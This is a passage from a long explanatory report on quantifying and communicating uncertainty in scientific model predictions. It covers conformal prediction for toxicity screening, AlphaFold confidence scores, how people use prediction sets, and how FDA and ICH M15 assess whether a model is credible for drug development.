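1. The developer trains a model and then leaves it unchanged.
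2. The developer runs it on 99 other chemicals with known Ames results, the calibration cases.
3. Each of these gets a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct label. A high score means the model did badly.
4. The developer sorts the scores and takes the 90th smallest as the cut-off, because (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90.
5. For a new chemical, the prediction set includes every label whose score would be no higher than the cut-off.

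If the cut-off is 0.7, the set includes every label with a probability of at least 0.3. The invented impurity from earlier, with probabilities of 0.62 for "mutagenic" and 0.38 for "non-mutagenic", would get both labels, which leaves the question open. An impurity with a probability of 0.85 for "mutagenic" would get only that label. For a numerical prediction, the score is the size of the error, and the range extends on either side of the prediction by the 90th smallest error.

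The method requires the new case to be exchangeable with the calibration cases, meaning the 100 cases were equally likely to arrive in any order. The new chemical's score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. This holds even for a terrible model, although such a model will often return both labels.

The guarantee is an average over many repetitions, each with fresh calibration cases and a new case exchangeable with them. The set contains the truth in at least 90% of those repetitions. Single-label answers can be right less often than that, because when there are only two labels, a set with both is always correct. If 10% of sets miss the truth and 60% of chemicals get both labels, all the errors fall among the 40% with a single label, and a quarter of those answers are wrong.

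### One small calibration set

A hospital or company normally calibrates a model once and then uses the same cut-off for every later case, so it matters how misleading a single calibration set can be. Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, tested this with a model that sorts images of colon tissue into nine types. For each image, the model gave a set of possible types, and the target was for 90% of these sets to include the true type (90% coverage). With only 10 calibration images, 19% of the calibration sets led to coverage below 85%. With 200 images, none did.

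Theory gives almost the same figure. With ten cases and a 10% error rate, the cut-off is the highest of the ten scores. Coverage falls below 85% if all ten happen to come from the easiest 85% of cases, and the chance of that is 0.85 to the tenth power, or about 20%. With 99 cases, the chance of coverage below 85% is about 6%.

Smaller shortfalls are still common. *Conformal Tradeoffs* (Zwart, 2026) simulated calibration with 100 cases, and coverage over the next 100 fell below the 90% target in 41% of runs.

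Kladny and colleagues argue that guarantees for a single calibration set become useful only when the set is very large. Zwart is more optimistic and proposes a stricter cut-off that gives a chosen level of confidence, such as 90%, that the rule in use will reach its target. With 99 calibration cases, the cut-off is the 94th smallest score instead of the 90th. In the simulations, this correction reduced the share of runs that missed the target from 41% to about 10%. It also made the sets of predicted labels larger, raising the average from 1.41 to 1.54 labels per compound on Tox21, a collection of laboratory toxicity results. With fewer than 22 calibration cases, even the highest score is too low to give 90% confidence, so the warning from Kladny and colleagues still applies to very small calibration sets.

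### The rare class can lose its coverage

A method can meet a 90% coverage target while missing more than half of a minority of cases, and more calibration data will not fix this. If it covers 95% of a majority that makes up 90% of cases, but only 45% of the minority, its overall coverage is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%. In a safety screen, the minority is often the toxic compounds that the company is looking for.

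Tursunbadalov and Tursunbadalov measured how large this gap is on four public datasets. They trained a model on half of each dataset, calibrated it on a quarter and tested it on the rest. They repeated this with ten random splits. They then tried class-conditional (or Mondrian) conformal prediction, a known remedy that calculates a separate cut-off for each label from the calibration cases that truly have that label. The target was 90% throughout.

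| Rarer class in the dataset | Share of compounds | Its coverage with one cut-off | Its coverage with separate cut-offs | Average labels per compound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks an enzyme linked to Alzheimer's disease (BACE) | 46% | 89.4% | 89.3% | 1.23, unchanged |
| Does not cross into the brain (BBBP) | 23% | 64.8% | 90.3% | 1.05, rising to 1.26 |
| Active in a cell-stress test (Tox21 SR-ARE) | 16% | 38.9% | 89.4% | 1.12, rising to 1.49 |
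| Failed clinical trials for toxicity (ClinTox) | 8% | 4.2% | 94.6% | 0.99, rising to 1.75 |

The failure happens because the common class is easy for the model to predict. Most calibration cases belong to that class and have low scores, so the cut-off falls to a level that many rare cases exceed. On the brain-barrier data, a similar pattern appeared with a network that uses the molecule's graph of atoms and bonds (63.3% coverage of the rare class) and with a language model trained on chemical formulas written as text (72.4%). It also appeared when the test molecules had ring skeletons absent from the training and calibration sets.

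Because overall coverage is an average, the minority's shortfall equals the majority's surplus multiplied by the ratio of majority to minority cases. On the brain-barrier data, coverage of the majority was 98.1%, which is 8.1 points above the 90% target, and there were 3.26 majority compounds for each minority one. This implies a shortfall of about 26 points, close to the measured 25. The majority's surplus is known only after the model has been run, so the paper overstates its result when it claims to predict the failure from quantities known before training. Class sizes alone do show how low coverage of the minority can fall. Less than 8% of the ClinTox drugs are toxic, so a method that never included "toxic" in any set would still have 92% coverage overall.

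Separate cut-offs restore the minority's coverage, but they shift errors to the majority without reducing the total. Per 1,000 compounds in the brain-barrier data, the number of minority compounds whose prediction set omits the true label falls from about 83 to 23, while the number of majority compounds rises from about 15 to 80. The number of compounds that get both labels also rises, from roughly 50 to 260. The paper's own figures indicate that these extra uncertain answers do not mostly concern the minority, as it suggests, because the share of minority compounds with a single label rose slightly, from 84% to 87%.

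Whether to accept this trade depends on how bad each kind of error is. The paper's cost comparison strongly favours separate cut-offs, but it covers only decisions about minority compounds and leaves out the extra errors and tests among the majority. For toxicity, separate cut-offs are probably still right, because missing a hazard is usually much worse than running an unnecessary test. But the ClinTox drugs get an average of 1.75 labels each, so at least three quarters of them get both labels, and most would need some other evidence. The ClinTox percentages are also rough, because each test set held only about 28 toxic drugs.

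### Unfamiliar molecules

Exchangeability fails when new cases differ systematically from the calibration cases, a problem known as distribution shift. This happens constantly in drug discovery, because chemists look for molecules unlike the ones they already have. Picking the highest-scoring candidates from a screen also breaks exchangeability, since those candidates are not a random sample of the molecules screened.

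Badkul and Xie tested several methods of putting a range around a predicted binding strength, using molecules with unfamiliar scaffolds (the core skeletons of rings and the links between them). The ranges were meant to contain the true value 90% of the time. Ordinary split conformal prediction and their own conformal method both achieved 91%, while the three other established methods achieved between 16% and 64%. Monte Carlo dropout, which runs a network many times with random parts switched off and uses the spread of the answers as the uncertainty, did worst. Its ranges were about a tenth as wide as the conformal ones, so they looked precise but usually missed the true value.

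The method's advantage over ordinary conformal prediction is that the width of its prediction ranges varies with the molecule, whereas the ordinary method gives nearly the same width to all of them. It did not improve coverage or average width. Coverage stayed close to 90% among both narrow and wide ranges, so a chemist could reasonably read a narrow range as a sign that a molecule is easier to predict.

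The 91% is encouraging, but it was measured only on these molecules. Badkul and Xie acknowledge that the mathematical guarantee can weaken when test cases differ from calibration cases. They varied only the molecules, and a new protein could be a harder test. Tursunbadalov and Tursunbadalov also used unfamiliar scaffolds, on the brain-barrier data. With a single cut-off, their coverage of the minority class ranged from 38% to 80% depending on the split.

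### Trusting only some predictions

Selective prediction means using a model's answer in some cases and not in others. Chow's rule does this well if the model's probabilities are correct. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (Bai and Jin, 2026) instead uses calibration cases to limit the loss from the predictions people use, without assuming that the probabilities are correct.

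A company choosing which molecules to pursue can limit either the total risk or the average risk per selected molecule. Suppose it screens 1,000 molecules, pursuing an inactive one wastes up to 1 unit of money, and the target is 0.05. A limit on total risk keeps the expected waste at or below 50 units, however many molecules the company pursues. If it pursues only 100, half of the money spent on them could be wasted. A limit on average risk would keep the expected waste at about 5 units for those 100. The total limit suits a company with a fixed budget for mistakes, while the average limit suits one that wants each list of selected molecules to be reliable.

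The method for the total computes a number E, called an e-value, for each new molecule. Bai and Jin construct E from the calibration cases so that E × L, where L is the molecule's unknown loss, averages at most 1. The company pursues a molecule only if E is at least 1/0.05, or 20. For every molecule it pursues, 0.05 × E is therefore at least 1, so L is at most 0.05 × E × L. Since E × L averages at most 1, the loss from pursued molecules averages at most 0.05 per molecule screened.

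Bai and Jin tested both limits on a dataset of 906 drug candidates, where a false lead counted as a larger loss if the molecule was harder to make. They chose test molecules that differed from the calibration molecules in molecular weight, then corrected for this by making calibration molecules that resembled the test set count for more. Average losses stayed within the limits across 100 runs. The limits also held for predictions of how long patients stay in intensive care and for AI-written reports on chest X-rays. For the X-ray reports, the loss was a weighted count of wrong findings, and the calibration set had only 100 cases.

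These limits also hold only on average, so a particular batch can exceed them. The correction for shift depends on estimating how the new molecules differ from those in the calibration set, and weighting cannot correct for the shift if the set contains nothing like them.

### From prediction sets to decisions

Two conformal rules with the same coverage can perform very differently in use. One might often return both labels and make few confident errors, while another returns a single label more often and makes more confident errors. Zwart therefore recommends fixing the rule, then running it on a separate audit set of cases with known labels to count how often each answer occurs with each true label.

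For one Tox21 test, which detects damage to mitochondria, Zwart reports enough figures to work out what each answer means to a user.

| Answer | Share of compounds | Share of these that are really active |
|---|---|---|
| Inactive only | 59% | 2% |
| Both labels | 23% | 13% |
| Active only | 18% | 60% |

The rule sets a separate cut-off for each class and aims for 90% coverage of both. Like sensitivity and specificity, coverage measures how often the prediction set is right for compounds of a known class. Because few compounds are active, 40% of those labelled only "active" are inactive.

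A company can use the audit table to choose the action with the lowest expected loss for each answer. In the earlier impurity example, testing was the best choice at probabilities between 2.6% and 50%. With the same losses, the company would accept compounds labelled only "inactive", test those with both labels and control those labelled only "active". A different ratio of losses could change these choices even if the model and its coverage stayed the same.

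*Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (Zhao, Jiang and Qi, 2026) compares two ways for a manager to act on a numerical forecast. The first is to choose the action with the best worst case across the conformal range. The second is to set an acceptable result, such as a maximum cost, and choose the action for which the overshoot grows most slowly as the forecast error grows. The paper shows that under certain mathematical conditions the two approaches lead to the same set of possible decisions, so a manager can translate a reliability level into a cost target and see how much the cost would rise with greater reliability. Its real-world example is stock control at an online grocer, so its usefulness for scientific decisions is still an open question.

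### AlphaFold's confidence scores

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the three-dimensional shape of proteins, gives each residue (amino-acid unit) in a protein a confidence score from 0 to 100, called pLDDT. The score estimates how well the predicted distances between that residue and its surroundings would match an experimental structure. It is not a probability, so a score of 90 does not mean a 90% chance of being right. DeepMind found that the score was too high about as often as it was too low, and that its correlation with actual accuracy was 0.76.

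Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023) compared AlphaFold's predictions with crystal structures in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*. They measured errors in ångströms (Å); a typical bond between two carbon atoms is about 1.5 Å long. As a benchmark, they used pairs of crystal structures of the same molecule packed in different ways.

| AlphaFold's confidence | Median error | Share of residues off by more than 2 Å |
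|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| 80 to 90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| 70 to 80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| Below 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |
| *Two crystal structures of the same molecule* | *0.3 Å* | *5%* |

The confidence score clearly separates better predictions from worse ones, but one in ten of the most confident residues was off by more than 2 Å, twice the rate found between crystal structures. An error of 1 Å may not matter to a biologist comparing distantly related proteins, but it could mislead a chemist fitting a drug into a binding pocket. The figures for lower scores are less certain, because 86% of the residues in the study scored above 90, compared with 36% across human proteins.

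A predicted protein structure can also have the wrong overall shape despite high confidence scores throughout. In predictions with moderate to high confidence, distances between atoms 4 to 8 Å apart were typically off by 0.1 Å, and distances between atoms about 50 Å apart by 0.7 Å. Each region can be accurate even when its position relative to the others is slightly off.

Newer systems such as AlphaFold 3 predict the structure of a protein together with a ligand, a small molecule bound to it. *Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding* (Broster, Popovic and colleagues, 2026) tested seven of these systems, with 25 predictions for each protein and ligand. It counted a prediction as correct if the ligand was within 2 Å of its true position and most of its contacts with the protein were right. The prediction with the highest confidence in the fit between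 protein and ligand was correct 60.4% of the time, compared with 58.6% for a prediction chosen at random.

This is partly because in about three quarters of cases, the 25 predictions were either all correct or all wrong, so it didn't matter which one was chosen. Confidence was more useful for judging whether the top prediction was correct. Given one correct and one incorrect top prediction, the correct one had the higher confidence about 76% of the time. Agreement among the 25 predictions did better, at 87%, and also beat similarity to the training data. To measure agreement, Broster and colleagues took the distances from each prediction to its three closest neighbours, counted anything beyond 2 Å as no agreement, and averaged the results.

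Agreement among the 25 predictions can still mislead, because they all come from the same model and share its systematic errors. Even when all 25 placed the ligand within 0.5 Å of one another, about 7% of the predictions were wrong.

*Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* tested three of these systems on 489 ligands bound to a single coronavirus protein. The experimental structures all postdated the systems' training data. AlphaFold 3, Boltz-2 and Chai-1 each placed more than half of the ligands within 2 Å of their experimental positions, but they missed common changes in the protein's shape, such as the opening of a large loop. For AlphaFold 3 and Chai-1, confidence in a ligand's position was only weakly related to its potency. A chemist deciding which molecules to make therefore needs a separate estimate of binding strength, and Boltz-2's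 estimate tracked measured potency best in this comparison.

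## Presenting uncertainty to the people who decide

The person who decides what to do about an impurity often sees only one line about the model's prediction in a report. The form of that line can change the decision.

In the earlier example where 30% of impurities were mutagens, the model cleared 655 impurities, and 60 of those were mutagens. A newly cleared impurity therefore has about a 9% chance of being a mutagen, which is above the company's 5% threshold for controlling an impurity. The table shows six ways to report this prediction.

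| Form | What the reader sees | What the reader cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | "9% chance of being a mutagen" | How much data the figure rests on |
| Range | "Between a 7% and a 12% chance" | Why the range is that wide |
| Frequency | "9 in 100 impurities like this one are mutagens" | Which impurities count as "like this one" |
| Verbal label | "Very unlikely to be a mutagen" | Whether the chance is 1% or 9% |
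| Set of possible answers | "Non-mutagenic" | That the risk is above the company's threshold |
| "Undecided" flag | "Undecided: test" | Which answer is more likely, and by how much |

The range is the usual 95% statistical interval for 60 cases out of 655. The label comes from the scale used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. On that scale, "very unlikely" means a probability of 0 to 10%. The set includes every label with a probability of at least 30%, the conformal cut-off from the earlier example. The flag follows Chow's rule, assuming a test costs half a unit.

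A manager who reads the set would probably accept the impurity, while one who reads the flag would send it for testing. Only the probability, the range and the frequency show that the risk is above 5%. The frequency gives the same number as the probability, but it prompts the reader to ask "100 of what?" and check the base rate. The flag depends on someone's estimate of the losses, so it suits only readers who would weigh those losses in roughly the same way.

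### Words for probabilities

The IPCC's reports use a fixed list of terms, such as "likely" and "very unlikely", each defined numerically. According to the FERN news article *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*, researchers asked 10,000 people in 24 countries what the terms meant, and only 27% interpreted them as the IPCC does. When people also saw the numbers, the figure rose to 40%. Most people took high probabilities to be lower than the IPCC meant and low probabilities to be higher. One of the researchers said that people's opinions affected how they interpreted the terms.

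Such errors can change a decision. If a toxicologist writes "very unlikely" to mean 3% and the manager takes it to mean 15%, the company will control an impurity that it should have accepted. Even a manager who knows the official scale cannot decide from the label alone, because "very unlikely" covers probabilities on both sides of the 5% threshold.

Budescu (2016), a psychologist who worked on the study, proposed that the IPCC keep its words but print a numerical range beside each one. Report writers could narrow the range where the evidence allowed, for example by writing "likely (65%–75%)" instead of a default of 60% to 85%. He argued that this would suit readers who prefer words as well as those who prefer numbers, and would help across languages. Language does seem to matter, since *Lost in translation?* found that British readers interpreted the words somewhat differently from the IPCC,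 while Chinese readers departed much further from its meanings and disagreed more among themselves.

N. H. Ravindranath, who helped to draft one of the IPCC's summaries for policymakers, saw no problem with the terms. Verma, Howgego and Padma report him saying that policymakers from 195 countries had understood them and that none had "raised any serious objection". This is weak evidence, since people who misread a word without realising it have no reason to object. Officials who use the scale regularly may still understand it better than the public does. The same could be true of a toxicology team with its own fixed vocabulary, but the team would have to check.

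### Whether stating uncertainty costs trust

Some scientists leave out uncertainty because they fear that readers will stop trusting them. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested whether this fear is justified. They ran five experiments, including a preregistered replication, for which they published the plan before collecting the data. According to AI Impacts' *Paper Summary*, giving uncertainty numerically made people less confident in the number but did not reduce their trust in its source.

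An honest writer should want readers to have less confidence in an uncertain number. The summary's conclusion is about numerical statements, however, and a vague caveat such as "there is some uncertainty about this figure" could have a different effect. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2021) also describes a growing body of research in which openness about statistical uncertainty does not damage credibility. These studies are about the public's trust in published facts, and a manager who has to approve a budget may react differently.

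### People working with prediction sets

Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, ran a randomised trial with three tasks: naming an object in a photograph shown for 0.22 seconds, naming the emotion in an online comment, and saying what kind of thing a name in a sentence referred to. For each task, 50 people worked without help, 50 saw the model's three most likely answers, and 50 saw a conformal set. The lists of three and the conformal sets contained the right answer about equally often, but the conformal sets were shorter when the model was more confident, and averaged 1.7 to 2.5 answers depending on the task.

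People shown conformal sets were more accurate than people shown three answers on all three tasks, by 0.4 to 0.7 standard deviations. On the emotion task, they were right 59% of the time, compared with 55% for people shown three answers. When the conformal sets for that task were slightly larger, averaging 2.8 answers instead of 2.5, accuracy fell to 57%. The sets did not consistently make people faster.

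The sets helped most when they contained only one answer. People then in effect saw the model's best guess, while the comparison group had to choose among that guess and two others. No group saw the single best guess every time, so the trial cannot show that a set is better than a plain prediction. On two of the three tasks, the model alone was more accurate than people with any kind of help. On the emotion task, the model alone was right 67% of the time.

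Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, did include the single best guess. They divided 600 people equally among four displays: no prediction, the model's single best guess, its top ten guesses, and a conformal set. The single guess and the top ten came with confidence scores, but the set did not. Each person labelled 16 images, choosing from 1,000 possible labels. The researchers had corrupted 12 of the images with effects such as blur, snow or frost, to imitate conditions absent from the model's training.

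| Images | Average size of the set | Accuracy with top answer | Accuracy with top ten | Accuracy with set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, corrupted | 5 or 28 | 90% | 86% | 80% |
| Hard, unaltered, smaller sets | 8 | 56% | 65% | 74% |
| Hard, corrupted, smaller sets | 30 | 17% | 36% | 45% |
| Hard, corrupted, larger sets | 91 | 41% | 30% | 51% |

People did worse with the set on easy images, probably because they had to look through extra labels when the top answer was already right. On hard, unaltered images, the set seemed to work best when it was small, although the statistical ranges for the displays overlapped. People's accuracy with the set fell to 53% when sets for these images averaged about 50 labels.

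The model's top answer was almost always wrong on the hard, corrupted images, but the sets still contained the right label 90% of the time, which explains much of their advantage. Without any prediction, people were right on 24% of these images whose sets were smaller and 52% of those whose sets were larger. A set of 91 labels was no better than no prediction, and showing only the top answer made people less accurate than no prediction did in both cases.

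The 90% coverage was not guaranteed, because corrupting the images breaks exchangeability. Zhang and colleagues found that coverage of corrupted images tended to stay around 80% in other samples, but a different kind of shift could reduce it further. Both experiments tested members of the public on everyday tasks. A pathologist choosing among nine tissue types would know much more about the task, and might need the prediction set less or use it better.

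### Why a valid set may not help someone choose

*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) argues that these mixed results reflect a gap in the theory. A reader who knows nothing that the model does not can compare a calibrated probability with a threshold and act. A prediction set does not show which of its members is more likely, so there is no single best way to use it to minimise expected loss.

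Suppose a patient has one of three conditions, A, B or C, with base rates of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and a 95% conformal set contains B and C. Hullman and colleagues describe several ways that a person might respond:

- Someone who divides the probability evenly gives B and C 50% each.
- Someone who relies on the base rates gives B about 63% and C about 32%, and leaves 5% for A.
- Someone who knows how past patients with this same set turned out uses those frequencies, which could be quite different.
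- A cautious person ignores the probabilities and chooses the action whose worst outcome within the set is least bad.

Two doctors who see the same valid set can make different decisions. If treating C is worthwhile only when its probability is above 40%, a doctor who divides the probability evenly across the set will treat the patient, while one who relies on the base rates will not.

The 5% for A is also a mistake, though an understandable one. Coverage is only an average, so the error rate for patients with this particular set may be much higher or lower. Hullman and colleagues point out that even published papers sometimes call conformal sets "personalized" measures of uncertainty.

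Choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad is mathematically justified for people who want protection against the worst case, and it may suit some medical decisions. For impurities, it would mean controlling every one that received both labels, however small the risk. An audit like Zwart's shows how often compounds with both labels are active. In the mitochondrial test, 13% were, while someone who divided the probability evenly would have assumed 50%.

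Even a perfectly calibrated probability is not the right one for an expert to act on when the expert has information that the model lacks, as when a doctor has examined a patient and the model had only a photograph. Hullman and colleagues therefore do not conclude that people should avoid sets. When there are a thousand possible labels, a short list saves attention, and clinicians have described using sets to rule out conditions that would make a treatment dangerous. With only two labels, as in the Ames test, there is little to shorten, so a probability is more useful. With many labels, a report can list the set and put a probability beside each member, provided somebody has checked the calibration.

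### Language models

Language models usually answer in prose, without giving a probability. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) studied how well readers can judge from the prose whether an answer is right. Their 301 participants read answers from GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 to multiple-choice questions, or from GPT-4o to trivia questions, and estimated the chance that each was correct. The researchers also calculated the probability that the model assigned to its answer, which the participants never saw.

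The models' internal probability was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one about 75% to 78% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Readers of the models' ordinary explanations were more confident in the right answer only about 60% of the time. The internal probabilities therefore contained useful information that readers did not get from the explanations. On the multiple-choice questions, readers also greatly overestimated how often the models were right.

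In a second experiment, the researchers varied the wording and length of the explanations. Readers were least confident after "I am not sure", more confident after "I am somewhat sure", and most confident after "I am sure". They were also more confident in long explanations (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model) than in short ones (24 to 34 words), but the extra length did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

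Steyvers and colleagues then estimated the effect of matching the wording to the model's internal probability. They did this by keeping only the responses that already matched, not by testing new readers. In these responses, readers' confidence was better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. Readers could tell that an answer was doubtful but did not know enough to find a better one. An expert might know enough, and could also look for other evidence.

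These models are now old, but *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), a preregistered study, found that newer models' confidence still exceeded their accuracy on average. The models were most overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, gave more nuanced estimates. The study didn't measure users' confidence, so it doesn't show whether readers of current models still make the errors that Steyvers and colleagues found. A scientist who uses a language model to write up a prediction should copy the original probability into the report, because fluent prose conveys it poorly.

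### A single number or a range

Decision-makers' wish for a single number is a common but weak argument for leaving out ranges. Many probably do want one, since it makes compounds easy to rank, but people's preferences are an unreliable guide to what helps them. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, participants offered an average of $1.70 to $1.84 to keep using each kind of display, although access to it had raised average earnings by only about $0.90.

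The range around a predicted quantity matters only when it crosses the decision threshold, provided the range has the right confidence level. Suppose an impurity has a limit of 1.5 micrograms a day, and the company wants to act whenever the chance of exceeding the limit is above 5%. It needs a 90% range, with 5% of the probability beyond each end. If the range is 0.8 to 1.2 micrograms, the chance of exceeding the limit is below 5% and the company can go ahead. If it is 1.0 to 1.8, the chance is above 5% and the company should act. The central estimates, 1.0 and 1.4, are both below the limit, so giving only those would make both cases look safe. A company that acts at 1% needs a 98% range.

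A range around a probability can cross the decision threshold without affecting the decision. Suppose the chance that an impurity is a mutagen is either 2% or 10%, depending on how well the model works on this kind of chemistry, and the two are equally plausible. If the company has to choose now between controlling and accepting the impurity, it should control it, because only the average affects the expected loss, and the average of 6% is above the 5% threshold.

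The range does matter if the company can find out how well the model works on this chemistry. At 2% it would accept the impurity, with an expected loss of 0.38 units, and at 10% it would control it, with an expected loss of 0.90. The average is 0.64, compared with 0.94 for controlling the impurity without finding out, so the information is worth up to 0.30 units. If the range were 7% to 12%, the information would be worth nothing, because the company would control the impurity anywhere in that range. Testing the impurity itself could still be worthwhile, since a negative result would change the decision.

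### What a usable report contains

Readers also need an explanation of why a range is wide. *ConformaDecompose* (Yapicioglu, Aksoy and colleagues, 2026) points out that the width of a conformal range does not show whether it comes from noise or from limited knowledge, so readers cannot tell whether it could be narrowed. The method starts with the range based on all the calibration cases, then gradually gives less weight to those least like the new case. If the range shrinks a lot, much of its width came from cases that were not very relevant. The paper presents this only as a diagnosis and does not claim that the narrower range keeps its coverage.

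For the cleared impurity, a report that the manager could act on might contain the following.

| Part of the report | Entry for this impurity |
|---|---|
| The question | Would this impurity give a positive Ames test? |
| The probability and range | 9%, with a range of 7% to 12%, based on 655 impurities that the model cleared, 60 of which were mutagens |
| The reason for the uncertainty | The model misses one mutagen in five, and 30% of impurities in this group are mutagens |
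| What would reduce it | An Ames test, at a little over $10,000 if the company can get enough of the chemical. Checking the model on more impurities would narrow the range but would not settle this case |
| Whether it could change the decision | The whole range is above the 5% threshold, so the company should control the impurity unless it tests it. A negative test would let it treat the impurity as an ordinary one. The test is worth its price if needless control would cost more than about $11,000 |

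If the writer doesn't know the manager's threshold, or if several readers have different ones, the last entry can give the point where the decision changes. Here, controlling the impurity without a test is better than accepting it if missing a mutagen is more than about ten times as bad as controlling a harmless impurity.

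## How much evidence a prediction needs for a given use

Before a company acts on a model's prediction that an impurity has a 9% chance of being a mutagen, it needs evidence that the model is good enough for that use. Evidence that is adequate for using a QSAR model to choose which new molecules to make first could be far too weak for using the same model to justify skipping an Ames test on an impurity in a pill.

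Regulators judge whether a model is credible for a particular context of use, meaning its role and scope in answering a specific question. The approach comes from engineering. V&V 40, a 2018 standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, covers computer simulations of medical devices (V&V stands for verification and validation). A simulation of an artificial hip, for example, might be good enough for choosing between two prototypes but not for replacing the fatigue test on the final design.

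The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) adapted the standard's main concepts to AI in *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), a draft guidance for companies that use AI models to produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. Its recommendations are not binding and do not cover drug discovery, so they would not apply to a team choosing which molecules to make.

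FDA's drug centre still described the guidance as a draft in mid-2026 on its web page *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*. The commissioner and the chief AI officer had both left by then, and *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports uncertainty about how fast the agency's AI plans will now move. The drug centre also plans further guidance on software assurance for AI systems in manufacturing and clinical studies, according to *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more* (Eglovitch, 2026).

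### FDA's seven steps

One of FDA's hypothetical examples concerns Drug A, which can cause a life-threatening reaction. In earlier trials, every participant stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose, although the data showed that some of them were at low risk. For the next trial, the company wants an AI model to predict each participant's risk from baseline characteristics and laboratory values, so that those at low risk can go home. FDA's process has seven steps:

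1. The company states the question of interest, which here is who can safely go home after a dose.
2. It defines the context of use. The model will sort participants into low and high risk, and nothing else will determine where staff monitor them.
3. It rates the model risk.
4. It plans how to show that the model is credible for this use, preferably after talking to FDA.
5. It carries out the plan.
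6. It reports the results and any departures from the plan.
7. The company and FDA consider whether the model is adequate for this use.

Model risk in step 3 combines two ratings. Model influence is how much weight the model's output has in the decision, compared with other evidence. For Drug A it is high, because the decision is based on the model's output alone. Decision consequence is how serious the harm would be if the decision were wrong. It is also high, because someone could have a life-threatening reaction far from treatment. FDA therefore rates the model risk as high.

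The rating does not depend on the model's accuracy, so even an excellent model would be high-risk in this role. The rating only determines how much the company has to show in step 4. FDA may ask for very little for some low-risk models, but for a high-risk one it may ask for a full account of the model, its training data and its testing. The company should test the model on data that the developers did not use, such as data from a different trial. It should give a confidence interval with every performance figure and explain how it estimated the uncertainty of the predictions.

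FDA's examples stop at step 3, and it sets no pass mark, though it advises stricter criteria for high-risk models. A decision threshold can provide one. Suppose 2,000 people take Drug A and 100 of them will have the reaction. Using a model with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%, the company would send 1,530 people home, of whom 10 (0.65%) will have the reaction. If a reaction at home is 500 times as bad as a needless night in hospital, the threshold for keeping someone in is a risk of 1/501, or 0.2%. The risk among those sent home is above that threshold, so the model is not good enough for this use, and the company would do better to keep everyone in.

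FDA lists five options for a company whose model falls short at step 7. The company can add other evidence so that the model has less influence, test the model more rigorously or give it more development data, add controls that reduce the risk, change the modelling approach, or drop or revise the context of use.

### Giving the model less influence

Suppose the company takes the first option and adds a blood test. A participant now goes home only if the model predicts a low risk and the blood test is normal. The test detects 80% of the people who will have the reaction and wrongly flags 10% of the others. If the test's errors are independent of the model's, it will find about 8 of the 10 people the model missed. The risk among those sent home then falls to 0.15%, below the threshold.

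The question of interest is the same, but the context of use has changed. The influence rating falls because the decision no longer rests on the model alone. Decision consequence stays high. FDA advises companies to rate it without regard to how they use the model, since a reaction at home is equally dangerous whatever evidence supported sending the person home.

FDA's other example shows that a lower influence rating can reduce model risk. An AI system uses camera images to check the fill level of every multidose vial of Drug B, an injectable drug. The consequence is high because the wrong volume could lead to medication errors. But the manufacturer also measures the volume in a sample of vials from each batch before releasing the batch, so FDA rates the model's influence as low. The table adds two variations on FDA's examples, rated by the same reasoning.

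| Use of the model | Influence | Consequence | Model risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A: the model alone decides who goes home | High | High | High |
| Drug A: a blood test can also keep people in (variation) | Low or medium | High | Medium, if FDA accepts "low" |
| Drug B: the laboratory also measures a sample | Low | High | Medium |
| Drug B: no sample (variation) | High | High | High |

With a medium rating, the company could justify less demanding acceptance criteria and less documentation than with a high one.

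### The international guideline, ICH M15

*ICH M15 Guideline on general principles for model-informed drug development* (2026) is the European Medicines Agency's text of a guideline that ICH adopted on 29 January 2026. Unlike FDA's draft, it is final, and it took effect in the European Union on 23 July. It covers many kinds of computational model besides AI, including equations for how the body absorbs and clears a drug.

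ICH also drew on V&V 40, so most of the terms match, though it calls decision consequence "consequence of wrong decision". ICH adds "model impact", which is how far the company's approach departs from what regulators normally expect, not its effect on patients. Replacing a routine study with a simulation could have a high model impact, and so be worth discussing with regulators early, even if an error would do little harm.

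M15 also differs from FDA's draft in how it handles cases where the two ratings that make up model risk differ. FDA combined low influence with high consequence to get a medium risk for Drug B. Under M15, the more important of the two factors may determine the result, provided the company justifies it. One company could therefore rate the vial system as medium-risk and another as high-risk.

The core of M15 is an assessment table in which the company summarises its case for regulators, with a separate table for each question. The company fills in the first eight rows during planning and the last two when it submits the evidence. For Drug A with the added blood test, it might write the following.

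| Item in ICH's table | Possible entry for Drug A |
|---|---|
| Question of interest | Which participants can go home after a dose? |
| Context of use | The model predicts risk from baseline data. A blood test can also keep a participant in hospital |
| Model influence | Medium: two sources of evidence determine the answer |
| Consequence of wrong decision | High: a life-threatening reaction away from treatment |
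| Model risk | High: the possible harm matters more than the second source of evidence |
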